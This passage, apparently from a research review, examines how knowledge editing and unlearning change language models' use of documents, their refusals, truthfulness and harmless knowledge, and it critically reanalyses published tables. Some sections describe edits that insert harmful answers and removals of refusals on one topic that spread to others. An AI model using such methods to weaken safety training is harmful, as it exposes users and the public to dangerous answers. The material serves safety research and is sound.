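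The shuffled-target control raises a separate doubt about LoRA. After 100 edits, aggressive LoRA had nearly the same spread ratio with shuffled answers (0.45) as with the real edits (0.49). The content of the edits evidently made no difference, and Anand calls the result an artifact of fine-tuning. At 1,000 edits, the shuffled answers ruined the model, so the control was no longer useful. The list of test runs includes no shuffled version of gentle LoRA, so its effect may also be an artifact.

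Other research makes this plausible. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions first increased its reliance on the text in its prompt and then decreased it, and that standard benchmark scores kept rising during the decline. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) also found in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* that such training can weaken a model's use of information the user supplies. A maintainer would face the harm whether editing or fine-tuning in general caused it, but the remedy might depend on the cause.

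### How well the result repeats

Anand repeated the gentle LoRA test with other questions, another dataset and another model. The rise in AURC was always far larger than with the matched noise:

| Test | Facts | LoRA, gentle | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 174 | 0.107 | 0.005 |
| No shared relations either | 196 | 0.118 | 0.002 |
| Reworded questions | 108 | 0.135 | 0.001 |
| ZsRE | 66 | 0.074 | 0.001 |
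| Mistral 7B | 167 | 0.090 | 0.004 |

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. On Mistral, applying the same 1,000 edits in three different orders raised AURC by 0.090, 0.149 and 0.047, and Anand declines to average them. On Qwen, Anand tested gentle LoRA in only one order, so the headline result comes from a single run. MEMIT's results on Qwen varied less, at 0.102 and 0.107 for two orders. A third order left MMLU at 57.25%, but Anand gives no AURC for it.

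Anand is the paper's only author, and no other group seems to have repeated the experiment. A useful replication would run gentle LoRA in several orders on Qwen with the full MMLU test, and include shuffled targets and noise matched on perplexity.

### No single layer responsible

MEMIT changes one matrix in each of five layers. Anand saved the five changes and added different combinations of them to the original model. Each change on its own had almost no effect, with a spread ratio between 0.97 and 1.03. All five together gave a ratio of 0.62. Leaving out any one of them removed about half of the effect, giving a ratio between 0.79 and 0.85.

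The changes must therefore work in combination. Together they reduce the spread by 38%, although their separate effects add up to only about 3%. A tester who checked the layers one at a time would have missed this effect. Anand doesn't report whether the model would keep the edited facts if a layer were left out, so it's unclear whether that would work as a simple repair.

### A test with retrieved documents

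The log-odds test restricts the model to two answers, so Anand also let it answer freely in a retrieval system. The collection contained a correct, an outdated and an adversarial document for each question, plus 600 unrelated documents. A search program fetched the top three documents for each question once, and every version of the model received the same three. These were always the three written for that question, so the model saw one correct document and two misleading ones every time. Anand calls this a stress test, since real searches would rarely return documents that conflict so much.

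Accuracy with misleading documents was 59.2% for the unedited model, 47.1% after gentle LoRA and 45.4% after MEMIT. The unedited model had answered all of these questions correctly without documents, so the documents lowered its accuracy by about 41 points. Editing lowered accuracy by another 12 to 14 points. Anand gives no retrieval results for the noise controls, so it is harder to tell how much of the further loss is specific to editing.

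The paper says that the rise in AURC ranks five versions of the model correctly by retrieval accuracy. But in the main table, gentle LoRA has both a slightly larger rise than MEMIT and slightly better retrieval accuracy, so the rise ranks that pair in the wrong order. The accuracies match 82 and 79 right answers out of 174, so the gap is probably three questions and could easily be chance. AURC does separate both edited models from the original.

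A maintainer could use AURC to choose between edited models, but not to flag individual answers. With gentle LoRA, the model's score after editing predicted which facts would fail in the retrieval test with an AUC of 0.701, compared with 0.523 for its confidence before editing. With MEMIT, the score after editing was close to chance at 0.513, and confidence before editing did better at 0.603.

### When a document contradicts the edit itself

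Most earlier studies test whether a model keeps an edited fact when given conflicting text. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024), 38% of the edited answers tested reverted to the original during a conversation, and in another 22% of cases the model settled on neither answer.

*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tests edits by putting a sentence in front of each edited prompt. For an edit that makes Michael Jordan a soccer player, the sentence might mention that he started playing basketball in high school. The researchers made 1,000 MEMIT edits to the chat version of Llama 3 8B and counted an edit as successful only if the output contained the new answer and omitted the old one. The success rate was 90.9% with no extra sentence, 72.7% when the sentence contained a word related to the old answer, and 46.4% when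 it contained the old answer itself. The paper's own editor, CoRE, prepares each edit with several different opening texts and keeps the model's activations similar across them. With the old answer in the sentence, CoRE raised the success rate only to 55.4%.

Newer editors may do better. In the SUIT experiments, Park and colleagues measured 88.6% for AlphaEdit and 92.0% for SUIT when the sentence contained the old answer. But they measured 73.6% for MEMIT, far above the earlier 46.4%, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

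AlphaEdit did much worse against full passages. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, used it to make 1,000 edits to the chat version of Llama 3 8B, then had the model choose between the old and new answers. The edited model picked the new answer 79.4% of the time without a passage, but only 5.9% of the time with a passage supporting the old answer. The unedited model picked the new answer 14.0% of the time with such a passage. Editing had therefore made the model more likely to follow passages supporting the old answer, and it also made the model slightly more responsive to passages supporting the new one. The unedited model had written the passages for the old answer, which may have made them unusually persuasive.

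An edit can also change how a model uses the text in its prompt when it answers a question about another subject. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, made single edits to GPT-J, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to New York, then put the edited statement before a question about another subject, such as the location of the Louvre. The model preferred the right answer in 62.0% of cases before editing and 30.4% after a ROME edit. The researchers traced much of the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier words, which had shifted too strongly toward the edited subject. Restoring the original attention weights in ten layers made the right answers more likely. This can't directly explain Anand's results, since those questions share no subject with the edits, but a similar test of attention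 might help find the cause.

Changing weights doesn't always make a model worse at using documents. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that writes a document's content into the weights and also puts the document in the prompt. This system followed contradicting documents more accurately than systems that did only one of the two. But its weights and prompt carried the same content, while Anand's edits were unrelated to the passages.

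Unlearning can have the opposite effect. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) removed facts about invented authors from two models, then supplied the same facts in the prompt. All six unlearning methods made the models worse at using these facts, and RMU, which scrambles activations, scored below 0.05 out of 1. The researchers then added a training term that keeps the model's answers close to the original model's when the document is present. Averaged over three methods, the score rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma 2B and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3 8B, and the models forgot about as well as before. An editor could include a similar term for documents about facts it isn't supposed to change, but nobody seems to have tried this against the harm that Anand measured.

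## Refusal and truthfulness after edits and removals

Developers train most chat models to decline some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Editing could weaken this training or make a model so cautious that it declines harmless requests too. It could also make a model repeat popular falsehoods. Papers on editing often group these changes under "safety", although a model can improve in one respect while getting worse in another.

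### Why one safety score isn't enough

Testers measure the three behaviors in different ways:

- Refusal is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. A person, a trained classifier or another language model reads each written answer and decides. Many papers report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.
- Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Tests such as XSTest use harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.
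- Truthfulness is how often the model prefers or states what is true. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. In the multiple-choice version, the model only has to give the true option a higher probability than the false ones.

A single score for harmful and harmless requests can hide a change in what a model refuses. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones, so it responds properly to 180 of the 200, or 90%. After editing, it refuses 80 of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. The score is still 90%, but the model now complies with twice as many harmful requests.

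Refusal and over-refusal often rise together. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) notes this for most safety-trained models, and *Steer2Edit* (2026) found that fine-tuning a whole model on a small set of examples raised refusal but also made it decline harmless queries. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers an explanation similar to the gradient account of ripple effects. Training a model to refuse one prompt also affects prompts it processes similarly, and it processes prompts that only look toxic very similarly to toxic ones.

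In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that changes that raised the TruthfulQA score of Llama 3 8B's chat version also made it comply with more harmful requests. A tester who measured safety only with TruthfulQA would have recorded an improvement.

### TruthfulQA and ToxiGen after up to 1,000 edits

Li and colleagues included two safety tests in their 2024 experiments with false facts from CounterFact. One was the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The other was ToxiGen, in which the model labels statements about groups of people as hateful or not. Their results for the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, in percent, include these:

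| Method and edits | Llama 2, TruthfulQA | Llama 2, ToxiGen | Mistral, TruthfulQA | Mistral, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 30.2 | 51.8 | 39.2 | 49.0 |
| ROME, 10 | 29.6 | 50.8 | 38.9 | 47.4 |
| ROME, 20 | 29.1 | 48.7 | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| ROME, 50 | 25.0 | 49.6 | 26.4 | 45.0 |
| ROME, 100 | 29.7 | 51.4 | 28.3 | 52.5 |
| MEMIT, 20 | 30.0 | 50.2 | 39.2 | 49.1 |
| MEMIT, 50 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 38.1 | 47.7 |
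| MEMIT, 100 | 24.7 | 49.0 | 23.5 | 58.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that even dozens of edits can compromise safety, but their results support a narrower claim. After 20 edits, the largest drop in their table is 3.1 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. After 50 ROME edits, TruthfulQA scores clearly fell, by about 5 points for Llama 2 and 13 for Mistral. But the same edits also reduced both models' general ability, so the drop may be an early sign of collapse rather than a separate loss of truthfulness. Fifty MEMIT edits changed the TruthfulQA scores by only about 1 to 2 points.

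Several scores then rose at 100 edits, which Li and colleagues attribute to disruption of the model's knowledge. The ToxiGen results fit that explanation. The highest score in the table, 58.4%, comes from a model that scored zero on MMLU. Base Mistral rose from 42.5% to 56.7% on ToxiGen after 100 ROME edits, when its MMLU score was also zero.

The broken models repeatedly scored 43.3% or 56.7%, which add up to 100%. This pattern would result if each broken model gave every statement the same label, since its score would then depend only on which label it gave. The unedited base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored 42.8% and 42.5%, so they may also have given nearly every statement the same label. If so, their ToxiGen scores provided little information about safety even before the first edit.

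TruthfulQA has a similar problem with weak models. The base version of Llama 2 scored 25.2% before editing, and versions that KN had destroyed scored between 23.1% and 24.0%, so even destroying the model barely lowers its score. The chat version of Mistral started at 39.2%, which makes its results more useful.

The PMET results for the base version of Llama 2 at 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 edits should be ignored. They match the ROME results to within 0.01 points on both tests, although the two methods had very different effects on MMLU. Someone probably copied the wrong rows into the table.

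A more basic limitation is that neither test measures refusal, because the model never receives a harmful request or writes an answer. ToxiGen tests whether the model can recognize hateful statements, but a model that recognizes them could still write them on request. These results can't show whether edited models became more willing to help with harmful requests.

### Harmful answers after a single edit

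Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, did look at written answers. They used ROME to make one edit to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, then asked it other harmful questions from the same topic and from different topics. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was unethical. The results for six sensitive topics, as the percentage of unethical answers, were:

| Topic of the edit | Same topic, before | Same topic, after | Other topics, before | Other topics, after |
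|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 24.6 | 53.4 | 35.4 | 38.1 |
| Fake news | 30.1 | 66.0 | 30.4 | 34.5 |
| Cruelty and violence | 30.7 | 52.5 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 19.5 | 67.3 | 38.7 | 37.3 |
| Controlling learners' thoughts | 30.7 | 38.4 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| Weapons technology | 35.3 | 74.3 | 26.4 | 28.5 |

Averaged over the six topics, the share of unethical answers rose from 28% to 59% within the edited topic, but by only about 2 percentage points elsewhere.

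The small rise on other topics is the net result of larger changes that mostly cancelled out. On average, 14% of the answers on those topics went from ethical to unethical, and 12% went the other way. Some of these changes may come from randomness in the model's answers or GPT-4's judgments, and asking the unedited model the same questions twice would have shown how many.

Scores on the usual benchmarks barely changed despite the harm. In one test, the model's MMLU score was 46.86% before an edit and 46.82% after it. Among the models edited on the six sensitive topics, the one with the most unethical answers scored 30.1% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, and the one with the fewest scored 29.7%. Li and colleagues measured 30.2% for the unedited model, so TruthfulQA scores can stay flat while harmful answers become much more common.

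These results provide little evidence about ordinary maintenance, because each edit inserted a harmful answer to a harmful question. Hazra and colleagues call the inserted answers accurate information and present the result as a risk of adding accurate facts. However, they didn't compare these edits with harmless edits on the same topics, so it's impossible to tell how much of the effect came from editing the model and how much from teaching it to answer a harmful question.

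The effect also varied with the model, the editing method and the questions. With MEMIT, the average rate of unethical answers over the same six topics rose only from 28% to 35%. ROME edits to the chat version of Mistral 7B raised the average from 30% to 33%, but unethical answers about fake news fell by half. On a milder set of questions about health and medicine, an edit to Llama 2 reduced unethical answers slightly. Hazra and colleagues tried up to four edits per topic and found no consistent trend as the number increased.

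Reading the answers showed that when a model responded unethically both before and after editing, the later answer was often more severe. For example, an answer that hinted at a stereotype could become openly discriminatory. The counts missed this change because they recorded only whether each answer was unethical.

### Lost refusals spread to other topics

Some developers want a model to answer questions on one sensitive topic, such as security software that needs to discuss attacks. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a model can lose its refusals on one topic and keep them on others. They removed refusals on either cybersecurity or a broader category called safety, and then measured refusal on seven topics. They used the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The scores, in percent, were:

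| Measure | Mistral, original | Mistral, cybersecurity removed | Mistral, safety removed | Qwen, original | Qwen, cybersecurity removed | Qwen, safety removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
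| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) | 42.0 | 44.5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 47.0 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 59.1–59.7 | 59.4 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.5 |

Mushtaq and colleagues count a topic as affected if its refusal score fell by more than 15%. This threshold is sensible if it means percentage points, since a score near 50% on 100 prompts has a standard error of 5 points. By this standard, removing refusals on safety affected four of the six other topics in each model. Removing refusals on cybersecurity affected only safety in Mistral and no other topic in Qwen, although Qwen's refusals on sensitive content fell by 10 points. How far the effect spreads therefore depends on the topic and the model, and removing refusals on one topic sometimes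 has little effect on others.

When the researchers targeted safety, Mistral's refusal rate on cybersecurity fell from 67% to 10%, a larger relative drop than on safety itself, where it fell from 94% to 36.6%. A tester who checked only safety would have missed the drop on cybersecurity.

MMLU scores hardly changed, partly because Mushtaq and colleagues selected a version of each model during training whose score on five MMLU subjects had dropped by less than 3%. The results still show that a model can pass such a check after losing most of its refusals on several topics, but not that MMLU scores would have stayed flat without the selection.

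The over-refusal score alone would have been just as misleading, because it made Qwen look more helpful after the removal on safety. It fell from 51.5% to 10.5%, but the refusal scores show that the model had also become more willing to answer harmful requests.

Mushtaq and colleagues looked for an explanation in the original models' activations. In an early layer of Mistral, the direction for cybersecurity was most similar to the activations for safety prompts, while the direction for safety overlapped with all the other topics. Lost refusals spread in much the same pattern. These similarities could help a tester choose which topics to check, but with only two targeted topics, they are not yet a reliable predictor.

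In Mistral, adding examples of proper refusals on the other topics raised refusals on cybersecurity from 10% to 69.5%, while refusals on bias recovered only from 39.5% to 56.5%. The repair worked less well in Qwen, where refusals on cybersecurity rose from 13% to 55%.

The paper calls the spread "emergent misalignment", a term for broad bad behavior that appears after narrow training, but it measured loss of refusal, which is narrower. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning was "far from universal" across 12 open models.

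Removing hazardous knowledge might weaken safety differently from removing refusals. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that a model needs some of this knowledge to recognize danger. For example, a model that no longer understands security flaws might fail to avoid them in the code it writes. They also warn that losses can add up over successive removals. Both points are plausible, but the paper provides no measurements to support them.

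### Long runs of harmless edits

A maintainer who updates thousands of ordinary facts would want to know whether the model still refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and avoids falsehoods in its own words. No published experiment appears to measure all three after a long run of such edits. Li and colleagues made many edits but didn't measure refusal. Hazra and colleagues measured harmful answers after at most four edits, all of them harmful. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports safety tests on edited models, but only for Llama 2 edited with ROME.

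Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data is harmless. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on harmless data in nine languages. In some settings, the models then complied with unsafe requests four times as often. The result depended heavily on the language of the training data and the language of the requests, so an English-only test could miss the increase. LoRA-based editors fine-tune the model, so they might have a similar effect. The effect of MEMIT or AlphaEdit is harder to predict because they don't use fine-tuning.

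Any such experiment would also have to separate refusals from broken text. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, edited six models to stop them from giving harmful answers. DINM, an editor designed for this purpose, almost eliminated unsafe answers in a test of 50 harmful requests. But Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B were producing almost nothing except repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car. Car.", which the safety classifier counted as safe.

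The same problem appeared when Dong and colleagues made ten of these edits in a row and tested each model on all ten requests after every edit. Only Llama 2 7B improved steadily. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B began to produce very repetitive text. Ministral 8B stayed fluent but gave more unsafe answers, apparently because the edits interfered with each other. Qwen2 7B improved at first but got worse after more than eight edits. The researchers tried only one order of edits, so the exact numbers might differ with another order.

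Dong and colleagues now count repetitive answers as failures along with unsafe ones. Suppose a model refuses 85 of 100 harmful requests before editing and complies with 15. After editing, it refuses 60, complies with 10 and writes nonsense in reply to 30. A classifier that detects only harmful content would show safety rising from 85% to 90%, although the refusal rate fell by 25 points. Their count still leaves out over-refusal, so a model that declined every request would have no failures. Measuring over-refusal requires sending harmless requests too and recording whether the model answers them.

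## Gaps in harmless knowledge after unlearning

A damaged model can also write nonsense in reply to harmless questions, even when its benchmark scores look normal. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for such failures, which they call knowledge holes, in models that had unlearned harmful content.

### Four conditions and two sets of questions

A question reveals a knowledge hole if it meets four conditions:

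- The question is valid and well formed.
- The original model answers it well.
- The unlearned model answers it badly.
- The removed material doesn't contain the answer.

The last condition separates side effects from intended forgetting. It counts as a side effect if a model can no longer answer questions about what farmers use potassium nitrate for, but not if it can no longer explain how to build a bomb.

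Ko and colleagues tested four unlearning methods. LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD each removed 50 harmful examples, on topics such as drugs and weapons, from the chat version of Mistral 7B. All three make the model less likely to produce the harmful text and use a second set of texts to preserve other abilities. LLMU also trains the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful prompts. The fourth method, RMU, removed knowledge of hazardous biology from Zephyr 7B by scrambling activations.

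For the first set of questions, a language model picked four or five keywords from each text in the removed material and wrote a harmless question about each keyword. The researchers filtered out invalid questions and those answerable from the removed material, leaving 161 of these nearby questions for the first three methods and 105 for RMU.

The second set came from a search for failures farther away. One language model wrote questions, the unlearned model answered them, and GPT-4o mini judged the results. A valid question with a gibberish answer earned the highest reward, 10. Better answers earned less, and an invalid question earned nothing. Reinforcement learning then trained the question writer to produce more questions like those that had earned high rewards, with a bonus for variety. The researchers kept only questions with a reward of 10, then filtered them and removed near-duplicates,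 which left 75 to 350 questions per method.

The final quality score runs in the opposite direction from the reward. GPT-4o mini rated each answer from 1 to 10, and a 1 usually meant the answer was incomplete or meaningless.

### Results for four unlearning methods

The table gives each result before and after unlearning. "Lowest score" is the percentage of questions whose answers scored 1. ARC-Easy is a multiple-choice test of school science. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades written conversations from 1 to 10.

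| Measure | LLMU | GAKL | NPOGD | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby questions, average score | 7.3 → 3.5 | 7.3 → 2.3 | 7.3 → 3.7 | 7.8 → 4.5 |
| Nearby questions, lowest score (%) | 0 → 38.5 | 0 → 75.2 | 0 → 31.7 | 0 → 45.7 |
| Searched questions, lowest score (%) | 0.3 → 89.4 | 0.6 → 89.4 | 1.0 → 82.3 | 0 → 98.7 |
| MMLU (%) | 53.5 → 51.2 | 53.5 → 51.6 | 53.5 → 53.6 | 58.5 → 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (%) | 79.9 → 69.2 | 79.9 → 72.5 | 79.9 → 77.0 | 81.3 → 81.2 |
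| MT-Bench | 6.7 → 5.1 | 6.7 → 5.5 | 6.7 → 6.0 | 7.3 → 7.0 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | 56.0 → 60.7 | 56.0 → 58.1 | 56.0 → 57.5 | 55.3 → 55.3 |

The contrast is clearest for RMU, whose MMLU score fell by only 1.1 points even though nearly half of its answers to nearby questions got the lowest score. GAKL did worst on nearby questions, at 75.2%.

Ko and colleagues describe the benchmark losses as modest, which is fair for RMU but not for LLMU. LLMU lost 1.6 points on MT-Bench and 10.7 on ARC-Easy, so a maintainer who ran those tests would have noticed a problem.

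TruthfulQA scores rose for the three methods that used TruthfulQA questions as the second set of texts. The score stayed the same for RMU, which didn't use them. A test can't reliably detect damage to a model that has just trained on the test's questions.

The methods also failed in different ways. When asked how to wash your hands, the GAKL model began with correct advice and then repeated "here" over and over. LLMU's answers to searched questions were often readable but off topic, averaging 2.7 out of 5 for fluency and 1.1 for relevance. The other three methods scored below 1.3 on both.

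"Knowledge hole" may therefore be a misleading name, because a model that produces nonsense hasn't necessarily lost the knowledge. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that many unlearned models still recognize the removed material and answer badly in response to it. If a prompt combines a question about removed material with an ordinary one, the model may fail both. *RA$^2$* (2026) similarly reports that models unlearned with some methods kept their MMLU scores but failed the same kind of harmless task when the prompt also contained material close to the removed topic.

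### Finding failures and estimating how common they are

The 98.7% for RMU (74 of 75 questions) mainly shows that the failures recur when the model answers again, because the researchers kept those 75 questions for having already made it fail. It doesn't mean that the model fails on nearly all harmless questions. If a model fails on one harmless question in 1,000, and a tester tries 100,000 questions and keeps the 100 or so failures, the model will fail on almost all of those it kept. The result would be the same if the model failed on one question in ten.

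Ko and colleagues' tests of LLMU at different stages of training illustrate the difference:

| Training step | Harmful answers (%) | Nearby questions, lowest score (%) | Searched questions, average score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54 | 0 | 1.71 | 6.5 |
| 600 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.27 | 6.3 |
| 740 | 0 | 38.5 | 1.13 | 5.1 |

At step 600, the model failed on about one of the 161 nearby questions, but the search found a set of questions with an average score of 1.27. Between steps 600 and 740, the failure rate on nearby questions rose by 38 percentage points, while the average score of the questions found by the search barely changed. Most of the damage to nearby knowledge occurred as unlearning removed the last 4% of harmful answers, so a maintainer who can tolerate a few harmful answers might avoid much of that damage.

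The result on the nearby questions is closer to a failure rate because the researchers chose those questions without looking at the unlearned model's answers. With 105 questions, the 45.7% for RMU has a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 55%. But it applies only to questions that a language model wrote about keywords in hazardous texts. If one user question in 100 were of that kind, these failures would affect fewer than one in 200 of all questions, though they would matter much more to a virology teacher.

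Other research supports the RippleBench finding that harm fades with distance from the removed topic. *PreUnlearn* (2026) found the same pattern, with some loss even in distant fields. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that the model's answers changed more on texts it represents similarly to the removed ones, which agrees with the results on ripple effects. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) therefore tests removed, nearby and general content separately.

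The rates also vary from run to run. Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU three times, training all the weights instead of a LoRA add-on. The average score on nearby questions fell from 7.33 to 5.24, with a standard deviation of 2.05, while MT-Bench barely changed, at 6.62. The share of lowest scores ranged from 21% to 24% across three judge models, so the choice of judge mattered much less than the training run.

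A search is still useful because it can find failures that nobody thought to test. The searches against the Mistral models found questions about cooking, folklore and entertainment. But to judge how often users will see such failures, a maintainer needs a sample chosen in advance.

### Two attempts at repair

Ko and colleagues tried to repair the LLMU model by training it further on the nearby and searched questions that had exposed failures. One version used ordinary training, and the other pulled the model's predictions toward those of the original model. They then searched for new failures.

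In the second approach, they repeated the unlearning with some of the failed questions in the set meant to preserve ability. Each round used 600 searched questions, 100 nearby ones and 117 from TruthfulQA, followed by a new search. The results, in percent, were:

| Version of the model | Harmful answers | Nearby questions, lowest score | Newly searched questions, lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0 | 38.5 | 89.4 |
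| Ordinary training | 10 | 0 | 65.5 |
| Pulled toward the original | 90 | 0 | 15.0 |
| Repeated unlearning, round 1 | 0 | 8.1 | 87.1 |
| Repeated unlearning, round 2 | 0 | 65.2 | 94.9 |
| Repeated unlearning, round 3 | 0 | 27.6 | 91.7 |

Further training on data that included the nearby questions fixed the model's answers to them but brought harmful answers back. Pulling the model toward the original largely undid the unlearning.

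Repeated unlearning kept harmful answers at zero but didn't reliably protect harmless knowledge. After the first round, 62% of the 600 questions found by search in the preserved set still got the lowest score. Scores on nearby questions improved in that round, but in the second they fell below their level before any repair. The paper interprets these results as evidence that repairing some gaps opens others. However, each round appears to have been run only once, and the large variation between the three full-training runs suggests that chance could explain some of the changes. The high failure rates on newly found questions are also weak evidence of new damage, since the search keeps only failures.

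### Models that also take images

You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, extended the idea to models that answer questions about pictures. They took general patterns from the removed answers, such as step-by-step instructions or the phrase "fill A with B", and built harmless tasks around them. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table also shows how often harmful requests succeeded and the score on MM-Vet, a standard test of such models:

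| Model and method | Harmful requests that succeed (%) | MM-Vet | Quality on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, original | 65.0 | 23.8 | 7.17 |
| KL-Min | 60.3 | 24.2 | 2.85 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| RMU | 0 | 25.3 | 1.47 |
| SPAR | 0 | 25.4 | 7.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, original | 17.0 | 47.3 | 7.19 |
| KL-Min | 24.8 | 53.1 | 7.13 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 1.02 |
| RMU | 0 | 44.3 | 1.19 |
| SPAR | 80.3 | 54.0 | 7.16 |

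RMU repeats the earlier pattern on both models, with a normal MM-Vet score and very poor answers to harmless tasks. You and colleagues conclude that all the standard methods leave severe gaps that the usual tests miss, but their table contains exceptions. NPO reduced MM-Vet to zero, so an ordinary test would have caught that damage. KL-Min left no visible gap in Qwen, but it also failed to remove the harmful behavior there. On LLaVA, it left a severe gap and removed almost none of the harmful behavior.

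SPAR is the researchers' repair. It shields the most general patterns in the activations from the unlearning step and trains the model on ordinary phrasing with the sensitive words masked. It worked very well on LLaVA, but on Qwen it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 17% to 80.3%. You et al. suggest that SPAR wrongly treated Qwen's existing refusals as general patterns and weakened the model's safety training.

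### Removal requests that arrive one after another

All of these tests follow a single removal, but removal requests can keep arriving. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) evaluates unlearning on six criteria, including how well a model copes with successive removals. The model should also cope with large removals, keep its other abilities, and no longer reproduce the removed text, answer questions about it or reveal that it was in the training data. Lee and colleagues point out that European data-protection law can force developers to remove data in sequence. If two people ask 31 days apart and each request has a 30-day deadline, the developer can't wait to handle them together.

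They removed four sets of news articles, each about 800,000 tokens long, from Llama 2 7B one after another. The model's knowledge of the articles it was supposed to keep tended to fall significantly with each removal request. Removal doesn't have to cause this loss. In the single-removal test, a model never trained on the removed articles scored 55.0 on the retained ones, compared with 55.2 for the model trained on both.

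Ren and colleagues estimate how quickly such losses could add up. If each removal reduces the model's remaining ability by 3%, 20 removals leave 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. The 3% is illustrative rather than measured, although they say real losses per request are often much larger.

Measured losses are less regular. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, made five successive removals from a version of Llama 3.2 1B that had learned facts about invented authors. Each request removed two authors. Utility combines scores on the remaining authors, real authors and world facts, and it started at 0.599:

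| Method | Request 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.524 | 0.467 | 0.288 | 0.274 | 0.159 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.562 | 0.248 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| NPO | 0.584 | 0.568 | 0.535 | 0.529 | 0.496 |
| NPO with COP | 0.575 | 0.565 | 0.560 | 0.546 | 0.532 |
| ALKN | 0.534 | 0.338 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

NPO lost 17% over five requests, close to the 14% that a steady 3% loss per request would give. Training the model to answer "I don't know" looked better than gradient ascent after one request but collapsed by the third, so anyone who tested only after the first request would have chosen the wrong method.

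The researchers added COP, which saves the main directions of the activations that each removed text produces and lets later updates change the weights only at right angles to those directions. This limits interference between removals, much as AlphaEdit tries to protect existing facts. The evidence comes from one run per setting and models of up to 3 billion parameters.

Part of the loss may come from removing the same knowledge twice. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, found that earlier removals had already weakened the model's memory of material due for removal later. Applying the usual full-strength procedure to this material then did extra damage. Utility fell less when the researchers started each removal from the original model and reached a similar level of forgetting.

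Their method, ALKN, weakens the training signal for half-forgotten material and spreads the removals over different weights. It kept more than 95% of utility in their own tests but collapsed in Belieni and colleagues' tests. In a third set of experiments, it did reasonably well over 300 requests.

Those 300 requests come from Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, and they show again how little MMLU can reveal. The researchers compared Llama 3 8B with a reference model that had never learned the removed texts. Retained knowledge is 1 if the model matches the reference on texts it should keep:

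| After 300 requests | MMLU (%) | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 66.0 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.4 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on retained texts | 62.2 | 0.48 |
| NPO | 58.4 | 0.09 |
| ALKN | 62.2 | 0.62 |
| FIT | 65.6 | 0.71 |

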